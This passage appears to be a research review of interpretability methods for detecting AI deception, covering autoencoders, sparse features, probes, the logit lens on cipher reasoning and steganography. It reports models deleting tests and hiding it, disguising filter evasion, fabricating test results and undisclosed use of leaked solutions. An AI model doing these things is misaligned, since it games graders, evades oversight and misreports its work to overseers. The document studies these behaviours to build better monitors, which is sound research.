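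NLAs can also find things that SAEs miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of the Claude 3.5 Haiku model with the hidden objective. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. An SAE trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models are biased.

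This NLA began as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained some information about the biases. Its descriptions may have drawn on that information as well as on the activations. Either source would help an auditor find the objective, but only the activations would show what the model was representing during a particular answer. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help separate the two sources. The layer also mattered, as descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included specific biases but not the general idea.

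### Unwritten reasoning about graders

The most direct evidence of concealed reasoning in Mythos Preview concerns graders, the programs or models that score its work in training. In one episode, the model had to complete a task without macros, a kind of script. It used macros anyway and defined an unused variable stating that it had not. The verbaliser described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", though the model's own text never mentioned a grader.

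In a second episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that file on the grounds that removing a file is different from modifying it. Its final report did not mention the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The prompt had mentioned rewards, so some representation of grading is unsurprising.

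An SAE feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser because its output mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. The researchers did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this for a simpler case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the NLA's description of one token in the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it ran made it give odd numbers much more often, and worked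 better than adding a random direction. So information about the reward that the model never wrote down influenced its answer, at least in this toy setting.

### Later models

By June 2026, sparse features played a smaller role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a pipeline that used probes to flag transcripts. This pipeline covered every transcript during most of post-training, whereas the earlier one had relied on samples. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA to look for places where the model's internal representations did not match its stated reasoning.

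In one transcript, the model described an image in detail although there was only a placeholder where the image should have been. The NLA repeatedly described the content as fabricated. In another, the model was not allowed direct internet access, and a filter had rejected its first request. The model then rewrote the request to get past the filter, but presented this step as a check on whether the network worked. The NLA described this as a deliberate trick.

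A detector's label remained an unreliable guide to what it would detect. A probe for boredom flagged a case in which the model found and used a reference solution from the project's history, then left this out of its final report. Deception features can also fail to activate when a model lies, as they did in Secret Agenda.

The researchers also measured awareness of graders across coding environments used in training, using a somewhat different version of the model. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and had Claude judge the descriptions. Awareness was more common, and increased over training, in environments where the model could more easily exploit its grader. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer transcripts. Linear probes showed the same broad pattern as the NLA. The researchers could not measure awareness with the SAEs, either because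 the SAEs lacked the right features or because the researchers had failed to interpret them.

Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to advertise its good conduct, announce that it had followed instructions, or label minor decisions as judgement calls. It also lowered the model's reward. The effects were mostly on presentation, and Anthropic saw no sign of serious harm to the model's alignment.

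Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses the NLA investigator again, mostly on an early version of the model. This time, the transcripts came from monitoring the model's behaviour. Claude grouped the findings into ten patterns. In one, the model leaves out a caveat it apparently considers important. In another, it takes a step as if the user had approved it, when the user had not. A third is knowing fabrication. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA's description included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

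The word "knowing" does not establish that the model aimed to mislead. The conversation itself showed that the model had run nothing, so an activation could carry that information without any such aim. A good control would be a reply in which the model invents test results because a user asked for a fictional example. If the NLA described both replies as fabricated, it would be detecting invented content, whether or not anyone was deceived.

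Choosing transcripts by behaviour also means the investigator sees only conversations with visible problems, so it cannot find concealment that leaves no trace in the text. Internal evidence would be most valuable in those cases.

### The missing rates

The analyses in these three system cards show that examining a model's internals can reveal real misconduct. They don't give miss rates or false-alarm rates for detecting deception, or separate results for each concealment strategy.

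The closest available figure to a false-alarm rate is for a different concept, unspoken awareness of being evaluated. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions, the verbaliser's output suggested such awareness in seven, or 0.3%. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens suggested awareness, and they flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the tool was probably responding to the topic.

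In the same work, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test when given a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the text did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. However, the NLA's descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens next to where it was written. For Mythos 5, measures of evaluation awareness from probes, NLAs and direct questions to the model were only weakly correlated, and Anthropic could not tell whether they captured different aspects of it or were simply noisy.

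As for concealment strategies, four episodes from Mythos Preview can at least be placed side by side.

| Episode | What the model did | Sparse features reported | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked setting | Tried to get round a classifier | Evasion, secrecy, policy violation | Set out the workaround, not as evasion |
| Leaked answer | Omitted its source and disguised its precision | Cheating, avoiding suspicion, manipulation | Discussed how to avoid suspicion |
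| Macros | Fabricated a sign of compliance | None | Did not mention a grader |
| Deleted test | Omitted the deletion from its report | Self-aware rule-breaking | Justified the deletion, did not mention a grader |

Each row is a single transcript that stood out. None has a candid counterpart for comparison, so none could fill a cell in a heatmap. The transcripts also came from several versions of the model.

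Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would give a rough upper limit on how often the pipeline misses concealment. If reviewers found none in 300 transcripts, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. That limit is too high to be useful for rare behaviour, and it depends on reviewers recognising concealment. Adding transcripts with known concealment would be more informative. If the pipeline caught 24 of 30 transcripts for a given strategy, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 90%. That is precise enough to identify a strategy that the pipeline mostly misses.

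Anthropic already has transcripts suitable for studying omission. One of its honesty tests leaves the solution to a coding task somewhere in the files and checks whether the model admits to using it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Researchers could compare these transcripts with ones in which the model did disclose it, to test whether any feature marks the omission itself. They would compare them at the point just before the final report, before the transcripts differ in what they disclose.

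## Reasoning written in code

A model that encodes its reasoning may write out every step and state nothing false, but a reader without the key cannot follow the reasoning.

### Ciphers and cover texts

An encoded chain of thought can be openly unreadable or disguised as something else. Anyone can see that a passage in cipher is not normal text without access to the network's activations, but finding out what it means is difficult. In steganography, the text appears to be about another subject, so a monitor could read all of it without suspecting anything. For example, a chain of thought might seem to compare holiday destinations while also keeping track of a hidden calculation.

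*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of steganography. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has. In steganographic reasoning, it uses the hidden text as working memory, reading back each concealed step to work out the next. Although the title of the coin-flip work uses the word "steganography", the model that replaced "Heads" and "Tails" was not using it by these definitions, because its text was still recognisably about the same task.

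Models learn messaging and openly encoded reasoning readily, but they find it much harder to reason steganographically. Schulz and colleagues gave eight leading models instructions and worked examples, but with general-purpose cover texts, none solved the hidden problems more often than it did without written working. Reinforcement learning brought a smaller model to near-perfect accuracy on messaging and encoded reasoning, but its steganographic reasoning levelled off at 69% of intermediate values correct, where chance was 50%. When trained on completed examples instead, some models needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn steganographic reasoning as to learn messaging, and others never learned it.

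The exception was a puzzle whose solution involves many arbitrary choices, where GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% without written working. Agents also make many arbitrary choices in real work, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices. As of September 2026, they knew of no production model that reasons steganographically. Their results may underestimate what the strongest models could learn, because they tested those models only with prompts.

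Odd wording in deployed models is better documented. GPT-5's reasoning has included words such as "marinade" for no clear reason.

### A model that thinks in cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether researchers can recover the meaning of a visible cipher from a model's activations. They chose ROT-13, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. The open models they tried could not reason coherently in it when asked, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to do so. They collected the model's responses to ordinary user questions, used a program to convert the reasoning into cipher, left the final answers in English, and trained the model to imitate the results.

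The test consisted of 50 questions that each require two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model must first identify Sally Ride and then California. The model gave the expected answer 72% of the time when it reasoned in cipher. This figure is approximate because the answer key contains mistakes, such as listing New York as the birthplace of the doctor Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England. The mistakes do not affect the decoding results, since the researchers reversed the cipher and compared each reconstruction with what the model had written.

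### The logit lens

Their main tool was the logit lens, a method from 2020 that translates activations into words. To choose its next token, a model takes the activation h from the last layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix W_U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U h)

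The logit lens applies the same calculation to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model produced its next token there. This can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction that favours a word at the last layer may already favour it earlier.

In a toy vocabulary, "born", "city" and the cipher form of "born" have the unembedding rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the activation is (3, 1) in a middle layer and (1, 3) in the last one. The logits in the middle layer are 3, −3 and 1, which give "born" a probability of 0.88. In the last layer they are 1, −1 and 3, which give the cipher form a probability of 0.87. The lens therefore shows the English word in the middle layer even though the model writes the cipher form.

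Fang and Marks found that in the trained model's intermediate to late layers, the most likely token was often the English translation of the cipher word the model was writing. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. They compare this to multilingual models, whose middle layers represent text in other languages much as they represent text in the dominant one. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) studied ciphers in the prompt and found that six models did slightly but consistently better on tasks with a reversible cipher than on tasks with an irreversible one. It also found signs that models decoded the text internally.

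### Rebuilding the transcript

To reconstruct a whole chain of thought, Fang and Marks took the lens's most likely word at each token and dropped repeated words. A small Llama model, told only that the text was corrupted, then rewrote these fragments as legible English. Finally, a larger Llama model scored the result from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true reasoning.

Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers helped little, but keeping only the words that the lens strongly favoured improved the scores significantly. Fang and Marks call the final accuracy substantial, though they show the scores only in a chart. One baseline compared transcripts from two different questions. It is a demanding baseline because all 50 questions have nearly the same form and even unrelated transcripts will discuss birthplaces and capitals.

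The method needs no knowledge of the cipher, but the researchers used the true translations to identify layer 58 as the best, on the same 50 questions. An investigator without the key would have to choose a layer another way, perhaps by looking for the output that reads most like English. That seems feasible here, since for one question layer 40 produced mostly disconnected fragments, while layer 60 produced a recognisable train of thought.

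### Errors in the reconstructions

One question is about the US secretary of state in 2009. The model named Hillary Clinton throughout its reasoning, but the lens produced the fragment "Cond" several times near the start and shortened 2009 to "200". The rewriting model turned this into Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush, even though the fragments also mentioned Barack Obama. The reconstruction later named Clinton as secretary of state, and it correctly recovered the final answer, Springfield.

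In the Sally Ride example, the model wrote that she went into space in the 1980s. The reconstruction instead gives her year of birth as 1951, which is correct but appears nowhere in the reasoning. It also gives her birthplace as Sacramento, though the model wrote only that she was born in California. It omits the model's remark that some astronauts come from Texas or Florida.

The rewriting model evidently fills gaps with its own knowledge. This helps with questions about famous people but could mislead when the hidden reasoning is unusual. If the fragments came from a plan to disable a safety test, the rewriting model might produce a more ordinary sentence about running one. Repeating the experiment with invented people and places would show how much of the accuracy comes from the activations.

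The lens may have produced "Cond" because the model represented Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state until January 2009, as a possible answer before arriving at Clinton. Similarly, for a question about the president in 1905, the lens produced "McKin", although the reasoning never mentions William McKinley, who was president until 1901. The lens may pick up possible answers that the model did not write, or just words associated with the topic. Researchers could test which by removing the direction for "Rice" and checking whether the model's answers change.

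### Why a natural code might be harder to read

This test was probably easier than a natural case. The model learned the cipher by imitating translations of its own English reasoning, through a limited form of training that left W_U unchanged. Fang and Marks acknowledge that this training may have preserved much of the original model's internal representation of English. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word for word, and the model's activations might be less closely tied to English.

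The logit lens can also fail on ordinary text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it did not produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that a feature's representation can change from layer to layer. To address this, the tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. When a model reasons in cipher, however, that output is cipher, so the correction might learn to show the cipher instead of the English. Training it on the model's English answers could avoid this.

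Fang and Marks also tried probes for particular concepts. For Sally Ride, they took the activation for her name in plain English, subtracted activations for random words, and measured how closely activations during the encoded reasoning aligned with the resulting direction. The similarity peaked where the cipher text mentioned her, most clearly around layer 20, well before the layers where the lens worked best. The model therefore represents a concept similarly whether it writes in English or in cipher. To use such a probe, an investigator has to know which concept to look for.

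### Recovering content and detecting concealment

The logit lens, these probes and natural language autoencoders recover what the hidden reasoning is about. A concealment feature would signal that the model is hiding something without revealing what, so neither kind of tool can replace the other. The decoded reasoning about Sally Ride is harmless, and it doesn't show whether the model used a cipher to keep anyone from reading it. If applied to an ordinary lie in English, the lens would probably return the words of the lie, because the model is about to write them.

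A concealment feature would add little when the cipher is visible, because anyone can notice it. It would be more useful for steganography, where an investigator needs a reason to look. The lens might be less useful there, because the words it ranks as most likely could be those of the cover text, though Fang and Marks did not test this.

A feature that researchers find by comparing lies with honest answers might not be active when a model writes in cipher. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest situation for a detector, in which a model has a feature that must activate whenever it deceives or lies. Writing in cipher doesn't guarantee that such a feature will activate. When a model lies, what it writes differs from what it represents as true, and a lie feature may respond to that mismatch. There is no such mismatch when a model writes "she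 was born in California" in cipher and represents this as true.

The model also doesn't need to represent a reader from whom it is hiding its reasoning. Fang and Marks trained their model to imitate a format, and it may treat the cipher much as it would treat a request to answer in French. A model that learned a code because a filter penalised plain words might represent the filter, but its use of the code could later stop depending on that representation.

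### Testing a lie feature on cipher

A direct test would be to select features using lies in English and then measure them, without further adjustment, on true and false statements in cipher. Some of the true statements would come from a model that uses cipher out of habit, and others from a model that switches to cipher to evade a monitor. The table shows the expected results for three kinds of feature, relative to true statements in English.

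| What the feature marks | False, in English | False, in cipher | True, in cipher from habit | True, in cipher to evade a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English wording typical of lies | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Falsehood | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Hiding something from a reader | Active | Active | Inactive | Active |

A feature might be inactive on honest cipher text because the model is not lying or because the feature depends on English words. If the feature were active on the false statements in cipher, that would rule out the second explanation. Researchers would also need to check how well the SAE reconstructs activations for cipher text, because an SAE trained on ordinary text might do this poorly.

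The last column needs a further control, because a prompt that mentions a monitor could activate the feature by itself. Research on collusion between AI agents shows how serious this problem can be. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents secretly steered a vote. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which colluding agents hid signals in ordinary table talk. In each of four models, the best way of combining the agents' probe scores had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell the colluding games from the honest ones without examples.

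This apparent transfer from openly worded collusion to steganographic messaging may partly reflect the agents' instructions, because in both settings the colluding agents were told to collude and the honest ones were not. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added committee members who received the same instruction and refused it. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method could not tell the colluders from these refusers (AUC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its negative examples separated them perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the context. They did not repeat these tests on the blackjack games, so it remains unclear how much of the transfer depended on the instruction.

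The cipher experiment could use the same control by including responses in which the model is told to evade a monitor but declines and continues in plain English. Researchers could also train the motive into the model so that no prompt mentions it. When Mohsin and Rahman did this with a collusive goal, their probes still identified the colluding agents with an AUC of 0.995, although they note that the probes may have detected some other trace of the training. To reduce that risk, researchers could train two models on the same cipher text, then train only one of them to link the cipher to avoiding oversight. If a lie feature were more active in the model trained on this link when both models processed identical honest passages, that would be evidence that the feature responds to the purpose of the code.

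## Sixteen kinds of deception tested on ten datasets

The cipher test is still a proposal, but researchers have tried linear probes on many other kinds of deception. They disagree about whether a model has one internal signal for deception or a different one for each way of deceiving.

### The instruction-pair probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, provides much of the support for a single signal. They trained a probe on an instruction pair, two prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. After each prompt, the researchers inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply, leaving out the last few words. For example, the model processed "The blue whale is the…" under both instructions but never reached the word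 that would make the statement true or false. Since the words were identical, their activations could differ only because of the instruction, and the probe learned to tell which instruction preceded them.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on more elaborate deceptions, such as hiding an insider tip from managers or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The training examples were nothing like these scenarios, so the probe seemed to respond to a general sign of an intention to deceive.

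The probe also produced false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues note that it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that later work found it often flagged fiction and role-play. Its reported detection rate was at least 96% at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies. *Did you lie?* replicated the probe and found that the released code set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The AUCs are unaffected because they do not depend on a threshold.

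### Sixteen ways to instruct a model

Natarajan and colleagues kept this method but varied the prompts. They took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an instruction pair for each. The model also wrote seven control pairs for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, and 34 pairs that reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The table matches five of the 16 types with the closest concealment strategies discussed so far.

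| Type | What the deceptive prompt asks for | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Hide how it knows something, or leave out context | Omission |
| Partial truth | Share part of the truth without important details | Omission |
| Evasion | Deflect or change the subject without lying outright | Deflection |
| Counterfeit | Make up sources or evidence | Fabrication |
| Overt lie | State the opposite of the fact | Fabrication |

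None of the 16 types involves encoding, and deliberate underperformance appears only in the test data.

The model does none of these things during training. Its reply is always the start of a plain factual statement, so a "concealment" probe learns how an instruction to conceal changes the model's processing of that statement. Natarajan and colleagues think the probes capture deceptive intent, but the probes might instead capture a trace of the instruction, like the collusion probes that could not distinguish colluding agents from agents that had refused.

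The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. To find out which choices matter, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt pair, training facts, layer and tokens. They then used analysis of variance, which divides the differences in AUC among the probes between these four factors. If every combination appears equally often, the share for the prompt pair is:

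share = Σ n_p (A_p − A)² / Σ (A_j − A)²

Here A_p is the average AUC of the n_p probes trained with prompt pair p, A_j is the AUC of an individual probe, and A is the overall average. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%.

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only three layers, and including very early ones would probably have increased the layer's share. The prompt's share also doesn't show that different kinds of deception need different prompts, because it would be just as large if a few prompts worked best on everything.

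### One probe or a matched one

The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies. Five come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. The table gives the AUCs for five of the datasets and the average across all ten.

| Dataset | General honest/dishonest prompt | Best of the 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
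| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe averaged 0.721. This comparison is somewhat unfair to that probe, because the researchers chose it using 50 examples from each of only three datasets but chose the best type for each dataset using that dataset itself.

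On known facts from MASK, the general probe did worse than chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so most of the improvement to 0.697 comes from getting the direction right. Someone using the probe as a monitor could not know in advance to reverse its scores.

One example suggests a cause for the reversal. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the "overt lie" probe correctly rated it honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

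The probe for dishonesty under pressure did best on this dataset, and a concealment prompt worked well for deliberate underperformance. These pairings make sense, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards. It would also have seemed natural if the evasion probe had done best on underperformance.

The probe from the general prompt pair scored 0.518 on underperformance in Gemma 2 9B, close to chance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used essentially the same pair on a much larger model, and their probe scored above 0.96 on this kind of deception. *Did you lie?* tested 31 models and found that detectors of prompted lies generally work better on more capable ones. Some of the apparent variety among deceptions may therefore be due to the small model's limited capability. Natarajan and colleagues repeated only the analysis of variance on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so it is unknown whether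 matched prompts help as much there.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic because it uses whichever of the 16 probes scored best on each dataset. The underperformance dataset has 74 honest and 127 deceptive replies, so an AUC near 0.5 on it has a standard error of about 0.04. If the 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would beat the average by about 1.8 standard errors, or 0.07, by chance. All 16 probes score the same replies, so their errors are correlated and the real inflation is probably nearer 0.03 to 0.05.

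Luck of this size cannot explain the 0.32 gain on the known-facts dataset from MASK, and it probably doesn't explain all of the 0.14 gain on underperformance. It could account for much of the gain on some other datasets. The average gain is 0.108 over all ten datasets and 0.084 without the known-facts dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the best probes had won by luck. They split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half, and ranked all the probes on the other. Over ten random splits per dataset, the chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The rankings were very stable for lies told on direct instruction but much less stable for doubling down on a lie, where the rank correlation between the halves was 0.20.

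This check accounts for luck, but choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples of the deception in question. Anyone with those examples can train a probe on them directly, which gave an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A matched prompt is therefore useful only if someone can choose it from a description of the threat, without labelled examples.

### Type-specific and shared signals

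To test this, the researchers generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. They instructed the model to engage in that type of deception or not to, using different wording from the training prompts. The matched probe for each dataset was therefore known in advance and didn't have to be chosen by its score. It ranked among the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases. Random rankings of the 16 probes would put it there in three cases on average, and in eight or more only about once in 200 tries if the ranks were independent. The matched probe also outperformed the general one in 12 cases.

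Testing every probe on all 16 datasets produced evidence for both sides of the dispute. If the signal were type-specific, the probe matched to each dataset would clearly outperform the others on it. This happens for some types, and for counterfeit evidence the matched probe did far better than the general one. But on other datasets, nearly every probe does well. The matched probes for evasion, hoax and forgery have AUCs of 0.999, 0.993 and 0.989, but many unmatched probes also score highly on those datasets. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that part of what the probes capture is probably a shared signal.

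The test also relies on instructions to deceive, both to train the probes and to evaluate them. A probe trained with a prompt about fake sources might respond to another prompt about fake sources, even one worded differently, instead of to the deception itself. Replies in which the model refuses the deceptive instruction would be a useful control here too.

The researchers also calculated how closely the probes' scores agreed across all the test replies, and grouped the probes accordingly:

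| Group | Probes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| 3 | Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit | – |

The seven control probes formed a fifth group.

These groups do not match the distinctions between omission, deflection and fabrication. The two omission prompts are in the same group as the overt lie, and evasion is grouped with forgery. Counterfeit and forgery are in different groups, though both involve invented evidence. If the groups reflect how Gemma represents deception, a heatmap with one column per human category might separate kinds of deception that the model represents similarly.

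However, the correlations pool replies from ten datasets with different topics and formats. Two probes that both score corporate role-play higher than short factual answers will correlate somewhat even if neither detects deception. Calculating the correlations within each dataset would remove this effect. The second group is also far from a single signal, since a correlation of 0.53 means that two probes share only about 28% of their variance.

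### Lies across models, formats and languages

Nyoma's *Rift* argues for a shared signal. Besides the tests on different subjects described earlier, it examines whether a probe trained on one model can detect lies in another. Two models' activations are not directly comparable, because their vectors may have different lengths and the same position can mean different things. Nyoma therefore gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, and described each activation h by its similarity to the anchors' activations in the same model:

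r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈))

Rotating a model's whole activation space leaves these cosines unchanged, so the resulting lists of 48 numbers can be compared across models.

Nyoma used 24 facts and three models (Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2) with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.933. He also elicited lies with a second game, replacing the fiction game with a bluffing game in which the model must make a user believe something false. When both the model and the game changed, the average AUC was 0.821. This result is better evidence than the perfect scores across subjects, because the probe could not rely on the exact wording of one prompt.

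Prompt length could still explain part of the result, because the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held up, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and in one case the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUC near 0 means that the probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but with lies and honest answers swapped. Nyoma found that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding, and could not tell whether the original result depended on length or the padding had distorted the new one. He describes the shared signal as robust to length in two of the three model families.

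He considers the results across languages the strongest. A probe trained on English lies in Qwen had an AUC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with prompts of equal length. But the test used only one small model, and prompts of equal length can still differ in meaning. Multilingual models represent different languages similarly, so a probe that recognised an invitation to lie in English might recognise it in Russian too.

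The lies are also limited to false answers to simple factual questions, given because a prompt asked for a falsehood. Nearly all of them count as overt lies among the 16 types, and none involves leaving something out, changing the subject or misleading with a true statement. *Rift* and the results from Gemma do not contradict each other, because a model could represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in much the same way in five languages and still represent an evasive answer quite differently.

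The shared direction also failed to control lying. Nyoma added it to Qwen's activations on eight questions that the model could answer. The correct word no longer appeared in any of the eight outputs, but they were incoherent, and none contained a plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never made it answer truthfully.

### General and specific directions together

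Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both general directions, which work across kinds of truth and lying, and directions specific to one kind. Their joint probe worked on every kind in their data, which suggested that general directions exist. To look for specific ones, they found several directions that worked across kinds, removed them from the activations, and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still worked well on their own kind of truth or lying but were near chance on the others.

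They also found a way to predict when a probe would transfer. The usual cosine between two probe directions w_A and w_B explained only 56% of the variation in transfer. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, explained 98%:

cos_Σ = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one dimension and 1 along another, and the two probes have directions (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is −3/5, or −0.6, so they appear opposed. The cosine weighted by variance is 96/104, or about 0.92, because the activations hardly vary along the dimension where the probes differ.

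The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is not surprising that a probe does well on a dataset when its weighted cosine with a probe trained there is high. The measure does help correct the common mistake of treating a low ordinary cosine between two directions, such as "concealment" and "evasion", as good evidence that the model has separate signals for them. Two probes can have an ordinary cosine near zero and still detect the same thing.

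The general direction controlled the model poorly, as in *Rift*. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They point out that directions found with factual data have an advantage on factual questions. The general direction may also be only a sum of specific ones, in which case it would be useful for detection even if the model never uses it as a unit.

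### Choosing directions that transfer

If general and specific directions coexist, a probe trained on one dataset may rely on the specific ones. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether restricting a probe to certain directions helps. They trained probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using only role-play scenarios that give the model an opportunity to lie. They represented the activations by their first 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them.

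Yoo and Skapars first selected components with an idealised method that used labels from the target dataset. They added one component at a time, keeping whichever most improved the AUC on that dataset, though the probe's weights still came from the role-play data. Another method used no target data. GPT-5-mini read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely the component was to help detect unfamiliar deception. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that received a 6 in two separate runs.

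| Target | All directions | 19 chosen by description | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a trade to managers | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by description closed 78% of the gap in the first case and 25% in the second. A third dataset, in which the trader is asked again about the tip, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already reached 0.874. The 19 chosen components did better than both the 19 with the most variance and the other 81. Yoo and Skapars do not report a comparison with random sets of 19, which would show how much of the benefit comes from using fewer directions.

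The components chosen with target labels do not look like a single deception signal. None appears in the sets for all three targets, and the sets for the two trading datasets share no component, although both datasets concern the same insider tip. Several sets may work equally well, so the search could have picked different ones by chance. The components' descriptions refer to ordinary conversational behaviour, such as denying something instead of giving details, or hedging like a press office. One component that helped on two targets mainly distinguished talk of medical leave from talk of projects, and the judge gave it only a 3. Honest people also deny things and hedge, so a probe built from such components might produce many false alarms outside these datasets.

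### More data and more varied data

Adding more training data of the same kind does not solve the problem of poor transfer to new types of deception. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, small neural networks trained on instructed lies had an average AUC of 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on new types. Increasing the training set beyond about 560 transcripts kept improving performance on instructed lies but tended to lower it on new types. Transfer also depends on the model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that detectors trained on MASK worked reasonably well on another dataset for Llama models, but for Qwen models, catching 90% of the deceptive replies meant wrongly flagging over 30% of the truthful ones.

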